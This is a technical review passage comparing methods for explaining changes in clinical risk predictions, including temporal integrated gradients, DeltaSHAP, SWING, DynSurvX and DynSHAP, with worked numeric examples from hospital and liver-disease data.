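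The last method, temporal integrated gradients, uses the patient's earlier values as the baseline. It keeps everything before the comparison time the same and replaces each later result with that test's last value before that time. For example, suppose a patient's temperature is 99°F at noon, 100.1°F at 1 p.m., 100.2°F at 2 p.m. and 100.9°F at 3 p.m. The baseline for explaining the change since 1:30 p.m. is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1°F. The method then adds up the gradients between the baseline and the real values. In the earlier fever example, the sum includes the model's strong response around the threshold, which a plain gradient at 102°F could miss.

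The baseline keeps the time of every test and replaces only the results, so the explanation attributes none of the change in risk to the fact that a test was ordered. When a patient has a test for the first time, there is no earlier result to copy, so the developer has to choose a substitute.

For the lactate patient, this baseline would repeat the excess of 1 at hour 4, which gives a risk of 27%. The real excess of 0 gives 17%, so the new reading now gets −10 instead of 0. A doctor would probably find this more natural, because the latest test was normal. But the attributions add up to the 10-point difference from the baseline, not the full 14-point fall in risk. The risk would have fallen by the other 4 points even if the new reading had repeated the last one, because the older readings aged and dropped out. A similar gap can arise in a recurrent network like the one Hardt and colleagues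 used, because even a repeated value is a new event that can change the network's output.

### How the methods scored

Hardt and colleagues used more than 50,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III to predict whether patients would die in hospital. They limited the explanations to about 40 laboratory tests and vital signs, leaving out drugs because many accompany a high risk without causing it. For instance, doctors give norepinephrine to patients in shock, who are likely to die, but the drug lowers their risk.

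The doctor and two students who rated the 40 alerts could read each patient's chart up to the assumed ward round. They then saw the newer results that the methods had selected, in random order, and scored how clearly each showed that the patient had got worse. The instructions gave a lactate rise from 1.4 to 3 as an example of a 5, the top score. A method's precision is the share of its top three results that scored 4 or 5.

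The researchers also tested the methods on acute kidney injury, because its definition provides a standard for checking the explanations. A patient counted as positive if creatinine had met the 48-hour rule from the earlier creatinine case or if urine output had been very low for six hours. An explanation counted as correct if its top-ranked item was any recent creatinine or urine value.

| Method | Risk of death: precision of the top three (95% interval) | Kidney injury: top result correct |
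|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | 57% (47–68%) | 55% |
| Odds ratio, time restriction | 52% (42–62%) | 53% |
| Odds ratio, time-differencing | 52% (39–63%) | 40% |
| Rothman index, time-differencing | 52% (42–63%) | 44% |
| Smoothed step-by-step changes | 40% (30–50%) | 47% |
| Attention, time restriction | 33% (23–43%) | 30% |
| Gradients, time restriction | 31% (23–39%) | 52% |
| Random choice | 24% (16–33%) | 10% |

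The top four methods can't be ranked because their intervals overlap, but temporal integrated gradients did clearly better than attention and plain gradients. Plain gradients miss effects that have levelled off, and they have a second weakness in recurrent networks, which Hardt and colleagues demonstrate in a simplified linear model. In that model, an input's influence is multiplied by the same factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, a result from 50 steps ago keeps about 0.5% of its influence, and with a factor of 1.1 its influence grows 117-fold. Plain gradients therefore give the most weight to either very recent or very old results.

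Time-differencing did not improve the odds ratio's precision, which stayed at 52% for the risk of death and fell from 53% to 40% for kidney injury. One possible reason is that a creatinine rise of 0.3 can leave the result in the same range as before, which makes the difference zero.

The kidney results are also modest for a task with a known answer. Even the best method ranked something other than creatinine or urine first in 45 of 100 cases. Those explanations may have been wrong, or the network may have relied on a related test, such as blood urea, in which case a faithful explanation would fail this check.

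The earlier sepsis case shows why the two leading approaches can score similarly and still behave differently. The raters accepted the high temperature and low urine output that the time-differenced odds ratio selected, but not the oxygen saturation of 100%. They accepted all three results from temporal integrated gradients, including two blood pressures that were low only compared with this patient's earlier, normal levels, which had lasted several hours. From reading cases, Hardt and colleagues conclude that the odds ratio is good at finding very abnormal values and that temporal integrated gradients seems better at finding departures from a patient's own normal. The overall scores neither confirm nor contradict this.

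The ratings measured only plausibility, and the odds ratio, which does not use a model, scored 52%. The model that triggered the alerts was also separate from the models that produced the explanations. Hardt and colleagues did this so that alert quality would not affect the comparison, and they acknowledge that the explanations may therefore not be faithful to the alerts. For example, a drug order that the explaining network never received could have triggered an alert, and the display would still have listed three laboratory results.

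The study covered only rises in risk and only each patient's first alert. The raters worked from past records and made no treatment decisions, so their scores cannot show whether an explanation would help a doctor respond to an alert sooner or recognise a false one.

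## Computing explanations of change in real time

Hardt and colleagues explained alerts from old records, so they had no deadline. On a ward, the explanation has to appear while staff are still looking at the new risk. In 2025, Kim and colleagues published DeltaSHAP, an algorithm for this setting that uses Shapley values to explain the effect of the newest measurements. Kim and colleagues introduced a second algorithm, SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), together with the wrapper. SWING explains the change between two whole windows.

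### DeltaSHAP step by step

For a model that updates every hour, DeltaSHAP works like this:

1. Run the model on the current window.
2. Withhold everything that staff measured in the newest hour, forward-fill the gaps and run the model again. The difference between the two outputs is the change to explain.
3. Put the features measured in that hour in a random order.
4. Restore their real values one at a time in that order, recording how far the prediction moves at each step.
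5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random orders (the paper uses 25) and average the movements for each feature.

In symbols, the attribution of feature j is

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(S_{\pi,j}\cup\{j\})-f(S_{\pi,j})\big]$$

where N is the number of orders, S<sub>π,j</sub> contains the features that come before j in order π, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their new values.

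Suppose that staff record a patient's breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation at 14:00. The predicted risk is 20% without these readings and 42% with them. Two of the six possible orders might give:

| Order | Breathing rate | Blood pressure | Oxygen saturation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen | +4 | +14 | +4 | +22 |
| Blood pressure, oxygen, breathing rate | +6 | +10 | +6 | +22 |
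| Average | +5 | +12 | +5 | +22 |

Nobody measured lactate at 14:00, so it gets no attribution, although the model still uses the old value. A new reading that repeats the last one gets zero attribution, because withholding it does not change the prediction. A heart rate that has stayed at 120 for two days therefore no longer appears in the explanation, as Hardt and colleagues wanted.

With seven new readings, 25 random orders take up to 152 model runs. Running the model on every subset of the seven takes only 128, so in an hour with only vital signs, a program could calculate the exact Shapley values with fewer runs. Random orders save runs only when there are eight or more new readings.

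Kim and colleagues report a time of about 0.02 seconds per explanation on one graphics card in their main results table, but 0.05 seconds for the same settings in another table. They claim a 33% time saving over existing methods, the fastest of which took 0.03 seconds, so the claim holds only if the lower figure is right. The difference hardly matters on a ward, because even at 0.05 seconds each, explanations for 20 patients take one second.

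### What the final rescaling adds

After averaging, DeltaSHAP multiplies every attribution by the same factor, the change to be explained divided by the sum of the attributions. Kim and colleagues say they do this to reduce sampling error and make the attributions complete.

But each order in the table already adds up to 22, just as every order in TempShap adds up to the full difference. For three features a, b and c:

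$$[f(a)-f(\varnothing)]+[f(a,b)-f(a)]+[f(a,b,c)-f(a,b)]=f(a,b,c)-f(\varnothing)$$

The terms in the middle cancel. Averaging over such orders gives the same total, so the rescaling factor is 1 and has no effect. Sampling error affects only how the 22 points are divided among the features, and multiplying every share by the same number can't correct that. In the paper's comparison, all six scores were identical with and without the rescaling. Those scores depend only on the ranking of the attributions, so multiplying all the attributions by any positive factor would leave the scores unchanged.

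The rescaling step can even do harm. If a new fever adds 6 points and slower breathing removes 6, the factor is zero divided by zero, and rounding errors could turn it into almost any number. Rescaling can also hide a programming mistake. If the software filled withheld readings with zeros in step 2 but with the last recorded values in step 4, the attributions would no longer add up to the change, and rescaling would adjust them until they did. Dropping the rescaling and logging an error whenever the total is wrong would be safer.

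### The four missing points

DeltaSHAP gives the same result as temporal integrated gradients for the lactate patient, whose displayed risk fell from 31% to 17%. When the hour 3 value replaces the new lactate reading, the model predicts 27% rather than 17%, so lactate's attribution is −10 percentage points.

The other 4 points of the fall again come from the window moving forward. Kim and colleagues describe DeltaSHAP as explaining the difference between consecutive predictions, but their formula compares two versions of the current window and leaves out the change caused by that movement.

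The −10 is a correct answer if a doctor wants to know what the new lactate result did to the risk. It becomes misleading when a display presents it as the reason for the whole change. The same lactate model gives worse mismatches with other readings:

| Lactate excess, hours 1 to 4 | Risk on the screen | DeltaSHAP's attribution to lactate |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 0 | 31% to 17% (−14) | −10 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1.2 | 36% to 31% (−5) | +2 |
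| 0, 1, 2, no test | 35% to 42% (+7) | None |

In the second row, the risk falls, but the explanation lists only a reading that raised it. The +2 is useful because it shows that the patient's lactate has started to climb again, but it makes no sense under the heading "Why the risk fell". In the third row, the risk rises by 7 points without a new blood test, because a normal reading has left the window and the model treats a copied high value as a new one. An alert could go off with an empty explanation.

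A display could avoid this with one more line, such as "Older readings and window: −4". The software can calculate this value by subtracting DeltaSHAP's total from the displayed change. This takes no extra model run, because the system already has the previous prediction.

### SWING's path through real windows

SWING explains the whole change in a prediction, including the part that comes from the moving window, by changing both the baseline and the path of integrated gradients.

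SWING starts its path from the patient's own window one step earlier instead of scaling up from a window of zeros. If the two prediction times are several hours apart, the path passes through the patient's real window at each hour in between.

For a change between times T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub>, there are two possible starting points, the window just before T<sub>1</sub> and the window just before T<sub>2</sub>. SWING uses both and averages the results:

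$$\phi^{\mathrm{SWING}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(\phi^{\gamma_{i,2}}-\phi^{\gamma_{i,1}}\big),\qquad \phi^{\gamma}_{t,d}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,\frac{d\gamma_{t,d}(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The path γ<sub>i,j</sub> runs from the window that ends one step before T<sub>i</sub> to the window that ends at T<sub>j</sub>. For each reading, the integral adds up the small changes in its value along the path, each multiplied by the model's sensitivity to that reading at that point.

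To apply this to the lactate patient, suppose the excess was also 3 in the hour before the series begins, which makes the risk at hour 2 equal to 41%. The attributions along each path add up to the difference in risk between its two ends:

| Starting window | Total along the path to hour 4 | Total along the path to hour 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 (risk 41%) | −24 | −10 | −14 |
| Hour 3 (risk 31%) | −14 | 0 | −14 |

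Both differences equal the displayed change, and so does their average. The starting risk cancels because the two paths in each row begin at the same window. If SWING explained each prediction only from the window just before it, subtracting hour 3's −10 from hour 4's −14 would give −4. This difference would measure how much faster the risk was falling, not how far it had fallen.

In the lactate model, the prediction falls by 14 points between hours 3 and 4, when the contents of the window change from 3, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 0. The newest position drops by 1, which removes 10 points, and the oldest drops by 2, which removes 4. The middle position stays the same. SWING therefore assigns −10 to the newest position, as DeltaSHAP does, and assigns the 4 points missing from DeltaSHAP's explanation to the oldest position.

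This calculation keeps each attribution with its position in the window. Kim and colleagues assign attributions to readings at particular hours, which is harder because one position holds different hours' readings at the two ends of a path. Their printed algorithm does not explain how to convert positions to hours. If attributions were kept by position, everything in the formula would cancel except a single path from the old window to the new one, so the starting point would make no difference. It did make a difference in the paper's tests, which suggests that their program assigns attributions to hours. Running a toy model like this one after installing SWING would show which hour gets the 4 points.

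### SWING's guarantees, limits and cost

Kim and colleagues prove that SWING has three properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction change.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. A supplier can rewrite the software to run faster without altering the explanations, as long as the function it computes stays the same.
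- **Skew-symmetry:** swapping the two times reverses the signs. If blood pressure adds 5 points between 09:00 and 15:00, it subtracts 5 when the comparison runs backwards.

The last property holds only if the display follows the same outcome in both directions. The paper's default rule follows the outcome whose probability rose most, so reversing the comparison would switch the outcome from sepsis to no sepsis and flip the signs back.

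Like completeness alone, the three together are a weak check, because a method that always assigned the whole change to pulse would pass.

Completeness is also only approximate in practice, because the program replaces each integral with a sum over 50 steps. For predictions one hour apart, the longest path has two stretches of 25 steps each. For predictions 24 hours apart, it has 25 stretches of two steps each, so the sum could miss a sharp response to a threshold. The authors report stable results with 10 to 100 steps, but the total is still worth checking, especially over long gaps.

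SWING still requires the two windows to overlap. Its path could connect windows that are further apart, since neighbouring windows along it always overlap, but Kim and colleagues exclude longer gaps because the two predictions would then share no readings.

A path through real windows can also include unrealistic points. Halfway between two neighbouring windows, a single spike of 4 becomes two readings of 2. The model tested on MIMIC-III has separate columns for the levels of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, so if a patient's level changes, the halfway point describes someone who is half at one level and half at another.

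SWING takes 0.35 seconds and 448 MB of graphics memory per explanation. Plain integrated gradients takes 0.08 seconds and the same amount of memory. The paper says that SWING adds no significant computational overhead, but SWING takes more than four times as long, and the paper's limitations section mentions the extra computation.

### DeltaSHAP and SWING compared

| | DeltaSHAP | SWING |
|---|---|---|
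| What it explains | The effect of the newest measurements | The change between two overlapping windows |
| Access to the model | Outputs only | Gradients |
| Delayed effects | Can miss them | Can assign them to older readings |
| Imputed values | Get no attribution | Can get an attribution |
| Exactness | Exact total for the new measurements, estimated shares | Approximate total and shares |
| Reported cost | 0.02 or 0.05 seconds | 0.35 seconds and 448 MB |

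The hospital's access to the model may determine which method it chooses. DeltaSHAP works with decision trees or a supplier's closed software, provided the hospital can submit altered records and read the results. SWING needs a model with usable gradients and software that exposes them.

Delayed effects are the main argument for SWING. Suppose a model's risk estimate responds to a drug only two hours after the dose. When the estimate jumps, the dose is no longer new, so DeltaSHAP can't attribute the jump to it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss such effects. SWING can attribute the jump to the dose because its path includes the dose moving into the position where the model responds to it. One test of SWING used artificial data with a similar delay, in which the outcome changes two steps after a spike.

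In the earlier example, the lactate test was missing at hour 4, and a zero baseline gave the copied value +10. DeltaSHAP attributes nothing to lactate here because it always excludes copied values. When numbers are kept by position, SWING also gives the copied value zero and assigns the 4-point fall to the oldest position, but this result depends on how the program assigns numbers to hours.

The two methods are inexact in different ways. DeltaSHAP's shares can vary slightly between runs because the orders are random, so the software should save the random seed or use the same orders every time. SWING isn't random, but its errors depend on the size of the steps along the path, and taking more, smaller steps reduces them.

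The reported times exaggerate the difference in speed between DeltaSHAP and SWING because they come from different experiments. The same methods ran slower in the SWING paper than in the DeltaSHAP paper: integrated gradients took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.04, and FIT took 1.90 instead of 0.12. The code page by Kim and colleagues lists graphics cards with 24 GB of memory for the SWING experiments, and a hospital server may not have such cards. At the published speed, SWING would explain predictions for 20 patients in 7 seconds, which is fast enough for hourly updates. For 1,000 patients with updates every five minutes, one card processing one patient at a time would need almost six minutes and fall behind.

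The published examples show little about how DeltaSHAP and SWING differ. The DeltaSHAP examples include a fall in oxygen saturation from 92% to 60% that raised the predicted risk, and the SWING examples include a sudden drop in blood pressure at the last step. Both methods should pick up changes like these in the newest readings. (A loose finger probe can also produce an oxygen reading of 60%, and the attribution would look the same.) The SWING paper compares SWING with 14 other methods, but not with DeltaSHAP.

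### Choosing between them

A hospital could choose in this order:

1. Write the heading that will appear above the explanation. "Effect of the latest results" calls for DeltaSHAP. "Why the risk has changed since 09:00" calls for a method that covers the whole change, such as SWING.
2. Check access to gradients. Without them, the hospital can explain the whole change by subtracting two sets of Shapley values with a fixed baseline. If that takes too long, it can use DeltaSHAP for hourly changes and add the extra line for older readings.
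3. Run DeltaSHAP on past records and subtract its total from the displayed change each time. If the remainder is small whenever the risk changes enough to matter to staff, DeltaSHAP will probably do. If the remainder is often larger than the effect of the new readings, SWING is the better choice.
4. Put the lactate series, or another model with a known answer, through the installed software.
5. Time the software on the hospital's own computers with as many patients as it will have at the busiest hour.

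The clearest sign that DeltaSHAP is the wrong choice is an alert that comes with no explanation, or with one in which every attribution has the opposite sign to the change in risk. Staff may also notice that the attributions don't add up to the change shown on the screen. An occasional mismatch is tolerable if the display shows the remainder, but frequent mismatches mean that something other than the newest readings is moving the prediction.

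If SWING is a poor choice, its explanations may be full of readings that are about to leave the window. They may describe the model faithfully, but a nurse can't do much with the fact that a lactate result from two days ago has expired. DeltaSHAP would serve staff better if they keep searching the chart for the result that has just arrived. If explanations regularly arrive after the next prediction, the system needs faster hardware or a faster method. Totals that don't match the displayed change suggest too few steps or a programming error, so there is reason to check the installation before replacing SWING.

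## Explaining long-term risk that is updated at each visit

DeltaSHAP and SWING deal with risks that change from hour to hour. A clinic for a chronic disease may see a patient once or twice a year, and the doctor wants to know how likely the patient is to be alive in five years. Dynamic survival prediction gives a new estimate at each visit, using all the measurements so far and the fact that the patient has survived until now:

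$$\pi(t_H\mid t_P)=P\big(T\ge t_H\mid T\ge t_P,\;X_{\le t_P},\;W\big)$$

Here T is the time of death, t<sub>P</sub> is the time of the visit and t<sub>H</sub> is the later date. X<sub>≤t<sub>P</sub></sub> contains the repeated measurements up to the visit, and W contains fixed facts such as sex.

Surviving to a later visit changes a patient's forecast, even without a new test result. Suppose that, of 100 similar patients, 85 are alive after two years and 70 after five. At the first visit, the chance of reaching year 5 is 70%. For a patient who has reached year 2, it is 70 out of 85, or 82%. *Dynamic Prognostic Models for Colorectal Cancer With Liver Metastases* shows a patient whose predicted chance of avoiding progression and death rose over successive visits. Some of that rise may reflect the time the patient had already survived without progression.

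### Measurement, prediction and horizon

An explanation of such a forecast involves three times, and an attribution can vary along each of them.

| Time | Example | How an attribution can vary |
|---|---|---|
| When staff took the measurement | A blood test in year 1 | The test from year 1 may count for less than the one from year 4 |
| When the model makes the prediction | The visit in year 4 | The test from year 1 may have counted for more at the visit in year 2 |
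| The horizon, the date the forecast reaches | Year 7 | The latest test may matter more for surviving one year than for surviving ten |

The example follows *Individual dynamic prediction of clinical endpoint from large dimensional longitudinal biomarker history*, which used measurements up to year 4 to predict death within the next three years. The patients had primary biliary cirrhosis (PBC), a chronic disease that can end in liver failure.

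The horizon can be a fixed date or move forward with each visit. *Dynamic risk prediction of survival in liver cirrhosis* uses a moving three-year window. One patient's expected survival within that window fell from 2.58 to 2.27 years between the updates at six months and one year, when doctors diagnosed liver cancer. The two figures are comparable because both have a maximum of three years. With a fixed end date, the maximum would have shrunk by half a year between the updates, so the figure could have fallen even if the patient's outlook had not changed.

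Survival data are usually censored, which means that some patients' records end before the event and show only that they survived at least that long. In the PBC trial, as *Delayed kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* reports, 140 of the 312 patients had died by the end, 29 had received a liver transplant and 143 were still alive. That paper counts a transplant as censoring, whereas Nguyen and Guilloux count it as an event, like death. An explanation of their models may therefore partly show what leads doctors to transplant. (They also report that 57% of the records are censored, but these counts give 46% under their definition and 55% under the other.)

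### From fixed inputs to whole histories

Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, explained survival curves for patients whose inputs are recorded only once. Their method calculates Shapley values separately at each point on the curve, so the attributions are complete at every time, with the average prediction as the baseline. (The "(t)" matters, because *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) describes a different method called SurvSHAP, which explains groups of patients with similar predicted survival.)

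To test it, Krzyziński and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients with one factor that improved survival at first and reduced it later. They explained a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, and a Cox model, in which each factor multiplies the hazard (the rate of events among people who have not yet had one) by a constant. For the forest, the factor's attribution changed sign over time in 95% of patients. For the Cox model, which cannot represent such a reversal, it changed sign in none. But the forest's attribution for an input of pure noise also changed sign in 48% of patients, so a change of sign means little when the attributions are close to zero.

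Krzyziński and colleagues also explained a forest trained on 299 heart failure patients in Pakistan. For one patient, the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, lowered predicted survival more at later dates. They read this as growing importance, but even a factor with a constant effect on the hazard can produce such a pattern. Doubling the hazard squares the chance of survival. If the average chance is 92% at one year, 70% at five and 20% at fifteen, a patient with twice the hazard has chances of 85%, 49% and 4%, so the factor's attribution goes from −7 to −21 to −16 percentage points. They also offer a scaled version, which divides each attribution by the total size of all attributions at that time, making it easier to see whether one factor's share is growing.

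*JointLIME* (Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan, 2024) extended explanations to inputs that change over time. Like LIME, it fits a simpler model to the predictions for similar cases. The simpler model is a joint model fitted to reproduce the predicted survival curves as closely as possible, and the size of each coefficient is taken as the importance of that input.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,399 US mortgages, with default as the event. For one borrower, the changing input fluctuated widely while predicted survival stayed near 100% for about half the period. JointLIME gave the input a coefficient near zero and produced an almost straight curve that fitted the prediction poorly. The method gives an input's whole history a single coefficient, which Chen and colleagues consider easier to interpret than one for each month. But a liver specialist could not tell from that coefficient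 whether last week's bilirubin or a reading from three years ago mattered.

### DynSurvX's two stages

Nguyen and Guilloux's DynSurvX method screens whole markers before it analyzes periods. The method needs a single number to explain, and they mainly use the expected survival time between the visit and the horizon, which is the area under the predicted survival curve.

The first stage applies the general Shapley formula, treating each marker's history and each fixed input as one player. The value g(S) of a set S is the expected prediction when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest are averaged out. DynSurvX then computes each input's share by dividing the absolute value of its Shapley value by the sum of all the absolute values. Markers whose share is above a threshold go on to the second stage.

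The program sets this threshold from the data. It sorts each patient's marker shares from largest to smallest, averages the sorted lists across patients, and places the threshold at the first large drop. If the averages were 45%, 30%, 6%, 5% and 4%, the threshold would fall between 30% and 6%.

The second stage divides a marker's history into windows ω<sub>1</sub> to ω<sub>K</sub>, which form the set Ω. The Shapley value of a window is

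$$\phi(\ell,\omega_k)=\sum_{S\subseteq\Omega\setminus\{\omega_k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\big[g(S\cup\{\omega_k\})-g(S)\big]$$

where ℓ is the marker and S now contains only its windows. The program starts with one window covering all the readings and halves it. It then calculates each window's share of the marker's total and halves every window that reaches a second threshold, which is 1/K or a limit chosen by the user, whichever is lower. The largest of K shares can never be below 1/K, so at least one window always qualifies. Under the printed rule, splitting therefore stops only when the qualifying windows are too short to halve or the program reaches its maximum number of rounds.

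The program halves the readings by number rather than by time, so if a patient had many tests during one bad month, one window may cover only that month while another covers several quiet years. The window values may not add up to the marker's value from the first stage, because the window formula averages out all the other features. In the earlier example, lactate added 4 points alone but had a Shapley value of 12 because of its joint effect with breathing rate. Its window values would add up to 4 rather than 12.

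Keeping the two calculations separate reduces the number of subsets to evaluate. Together, five markers with six windows each and two fixed inputs make 32 players, which have about 4.3 billion subsets. Screening the seven whole features takes 128 subsets, and each marker that passes takes 64 more for its six windows.

### What DynSurvX found in three models

Nguyen and Guilloux explained three survival models. CoxSig is a Cox-type model that uses a mathematical summary of each marker's path over time. Dynamic-DeepHit is a recurrent network with attention. DySurv combines a recurrent network with a second network that compresses the patient's history.

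The first dataset was a simulation of 1,000 patients with five markers, only two of which drove a hidden risk level. The event happened when that level first reached a fixed limit. This made it possible to calculate how much each past reading contributed to the hidden risk, though the paper cautions that this quantity is not a Shapley value. The other datasets came from the PBC trial, with about 6.5 visits per patient, and from 3,253 breast cancer patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, with about 20 measurements each of two tumour markers, CEA and CA 15-3.

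| Model | Simulation | PBC | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxSig | Closest to the known importance, both early and recent | Mostly age | Both tumour markers and some age, with early and recent values |
| Dynamic-DeepHit | Found the main marker but favoured recent values | Bilirubin, then albumin and clotting time, mainly recent | Both tumour markers, mainly recent |
| DySurv | Spread importance widely | Clotting time, bilirubin, age and fluid retention | Mainly CEA, fairly steady over time |

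CoxSig was the most accurate model on the simulated data, and its explanations matched the known importance best. On the PBC data it was the least accurate, and it made little use of the blood markers that liver specialists rely on. These results are consistent with a faithful explanation method, because an inaccurate model has not learned the pattern that generated the patients' data. But an unfaithful explanation could also disagree with the known importance, and Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that when a model performs poorly, they cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong.

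On the breast cancer data, all three models had similar, moderate accuracy but relied on different inputs and time periods. Two of them could therefore give a patient nearly the same forecast with different explanations, and accuracy would not help in choosing between those explanations.

In a simulation where the true feature importance was known, DynSurvX matched it better than JointLIME, which missed several influential features, and WindowSHAP, which was less precise about timing. WindowSHAP used only 50 sampled subsets, but doubling the number made little difference. DynSurvX also took 41–80% less computing time than WindowSHAP, with the largest reductions when there were many markers.

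The paper also checks whether screening had discarded markers with brief but strong effects. Moving the first threshold up and down on the PBC data barely changed the results for Dynamic-DeepHit. The paper still recommends repeating this check on other data, especially where measurements are sparse.

Nguyen and Guilloux calculated average importance at two prediction times in each dataset and found that it changed as new measurements arrived. Some of that change could come from differences in which patients were included, because patients who died between the two times had no later prediction. Only 225 of the PBC patients were still at risk at year 4.

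### Disagreement about earlier visits

*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) explains the same kind of forecast without reducing it to one number. It divides the record into time bins, treats each feature in each bin as a separate player, and calculates a complete set of attributions for each horizon. One explanation can therefore show that a recent test matters for the one-year forecast and an older test for the ten-year forecast.

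DynSHAP has two main ways to replace a hidden reading. Kernel DynSHAP takes values from other patients, while Temporal DynSHAP uses linear regression to estimate them from the previous time bin. If a patient's bilirubin has been near 6 mg/dL for years, Kernel DynSHAP may insert a value of 1 between two readings of 6. Temporal DynSHAP would probably insert a value closer to 6.

Averaged over 62 patients in the PBC data, the kernel version gave almost all the credit for Dynamic-DeepHit's predictions to the last time bin, while the temporal version gave more to earlier bins. Strong reliance on recent data is plausible because the model passes the last measurement directly to its final layers. But an early measurement also helps to predict later ones, and the temporal version can credit it for that. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations could draw the wrong conclusion about whether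 the patient's history mattered.

The tests did not show which version to trust. When Anokhina and colleagues removed the inputs that each version ranked highest, Dynamic-DeepHit's PBC predictions changed by the same average amount for both versions, 0.0674. On simulated data, the temporal version had half the kernel version's error for DySurv but twice the kernel version's error for Dynamic-DeepHit. For Dynamic-DeepHit, the temporal version also did slightly worse than random numbers on one of two error measures.

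### Bilirubin at three visits

A hypothetical patient with liver disease illustrates what recomputed explanations leave out. Her bilirubin is 2 mg/dL at the first visit, 3 a year later and 5 a year after that. The last result is worrying because *JMbdirect* found that, in the PBC data, the hazard rises sharply when bilirubin exceeds 3 mg/dL.

Suppose a simple model predicts her chance of being alive at year 5. It starts from the figures for the 100 similar patients, whose bilirubin stays at 1. For each mg/dL above 1, it subtracts 6 percentage points if the reading is the newest and 2 if it is older.

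| | First visit | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline chance of reaching year 5 | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| First reading (2 mg/dL) | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Year 1 reading (3 mg/dL) | | −12 | −4 |
| Year 2 reading (5 mg/dL) | | | −24 |
| Her predicted chance | 64% | 62% | 52% |
| Newest reading's share of the attributions | 100% | 86% | 80% |

Between years 1 and 2, the newest reading's share of importance falls whether her outlook improves or worsens. Her predicted chance falls by 10 points because her bilirubin has jumped, and the share falls from 86% to 80%. If her bilirubin had stayed at 3, her predicted chance would have risen to 64% and the share would have fallen to 67%.

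DynSurvX displays unsigned shares like these. Comparing its explanations across visits can show that the model now relies on different readings, but not account for the change in predicted survival. The signed attributions come closer to doing so. The new reading lowers the prediction by 24 points and the year 1 reading raises it by 8 as it ages, for a total of −16. The baseline adds the other 6 points because she has lived another year and has less time left to reach year 5.

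A clinic that wants to explain the change could keep the signed Shapley values that DynSurvX calculates before converting them to shares. The clinic would also have to use the same horizon, markers and windows at both visits. DynSurvX chooses markers and windows again each time, and a marker that just misses the threshold would seem to lose its timing altogether. Alternatively, the clinic could attribute the difference between the two predictions directly, as with monitoring models. Either way, the display needs a separate line for the baseline, such as "Survived another year: +6".

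## Explaining a change caused by a new model version

The liver patient's three forecasts can be compared because the same model made all of them. Over years of treatment, a clinic will probably replace its model at least once, and a hospital can install a new version of a monitoring model while a patient is on the ward. The predicted risk or the reasons given for it may then change.

### What an update can change

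Retraining fits the model's parameters again, usually to newer records. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters the same facts for two matching patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. The later diagnosis isn't necessarily right, because adding training data sometimes makes a model less accurate. Training on the same data in a different order can also produce a substantially different model. If two hospitals retrain their copies of a model on local records, a doctor who works at both could get different diagnoses for matching patients on the same day.

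Recalibration adjusts a model's outputs so that predicted risks match the rate of events. The simplest form adds a constant to the log-odds. Adding 0.5 raises a predicted risk of 20% to 29% but does not change any attribution in log-odds, so the patient has a higher predicted risk for the same reasons. Attributions in percentage points do change. If a high lactate is the patient's only unusual input and adds 1 to the log-odds, it accounts for 12 points of the old risk and 16 of the new one.

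A change in data processing can change the predicted risk even when the model's parameters stay the same. Suppose the old version uses the latest lactate and the new one uses the highest lactate of the past 24 hours. If a patient's lactate has fallen from 4 to 2.5 in that time, the old version uses 2.5 and the new one uses 4. This kind of change can happen without anyone editing the model. In Hatherley's example, a hospital replaces its record software, and the same information then reaches the model in a different format.

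### Why equally accurate versions give different reasons

The kidneys clear urea as well as creatinine, so the two usually rise together. Suppose one version starts from a risk of 10% and adds 6 percentage points for each unit of urea above average, and the next version does the same with creatinine. (A unit here is one standard deviation, so the two tests share a scale.)

| Patient | Urea | Creatinine | Old version | New version |
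|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | 22%, urea +12 | 22%, creatinine +12 |
| B | +3 | +1 | 28%, urea +18 | 16%, creatinine +6 |

If most patients resemble patient A, the two versions are about equally accurate, and the training data give little reason to prefer either. Switching versions leaves patient A's risk the same but changes the stated reason for it. For patient B, who might be dehydrated, both the risk and the reason change.

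Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, measured the instability of individual predictions on three clinical datasets. GUSTO-I covers 40,830 people who had a heart attack, Framingham follows 4,434 people for heart disease, and SUPPORT covers 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients. For each dataset, they trained 200 neural networks on bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the same patients that repeat some people and leave others out. They compared these with a standard network trained once. On GUSTO-I, the standard network's predictions differed from the median of the 200 networks by 5.9 percentage points on average, a large gap in a group where 7% of patients died. The average differences were 8.8 points on Framingham and 9.2 on SUPPORT.

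The attributions varied too. On Framingham, which has only six inputs, diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important inputs for one network but ranked at the bottom for some others. Matijevic and Yau do not report how accurate each of those networks was. Their comparison of the standard network with a "stable" one is a better test of equally accurate versions. They trained the stable network with a penalty for departing from the bootstrap networks' predictions. The two networks ranked patients by risk about equally well, but on SUPPORT the correlation between their SHAP values was only 0.53. It was higher on GUSTO-I and Framingham, at 0.86 and 0.92 in the results section, though the abstract gives 0.894 and 0.965.

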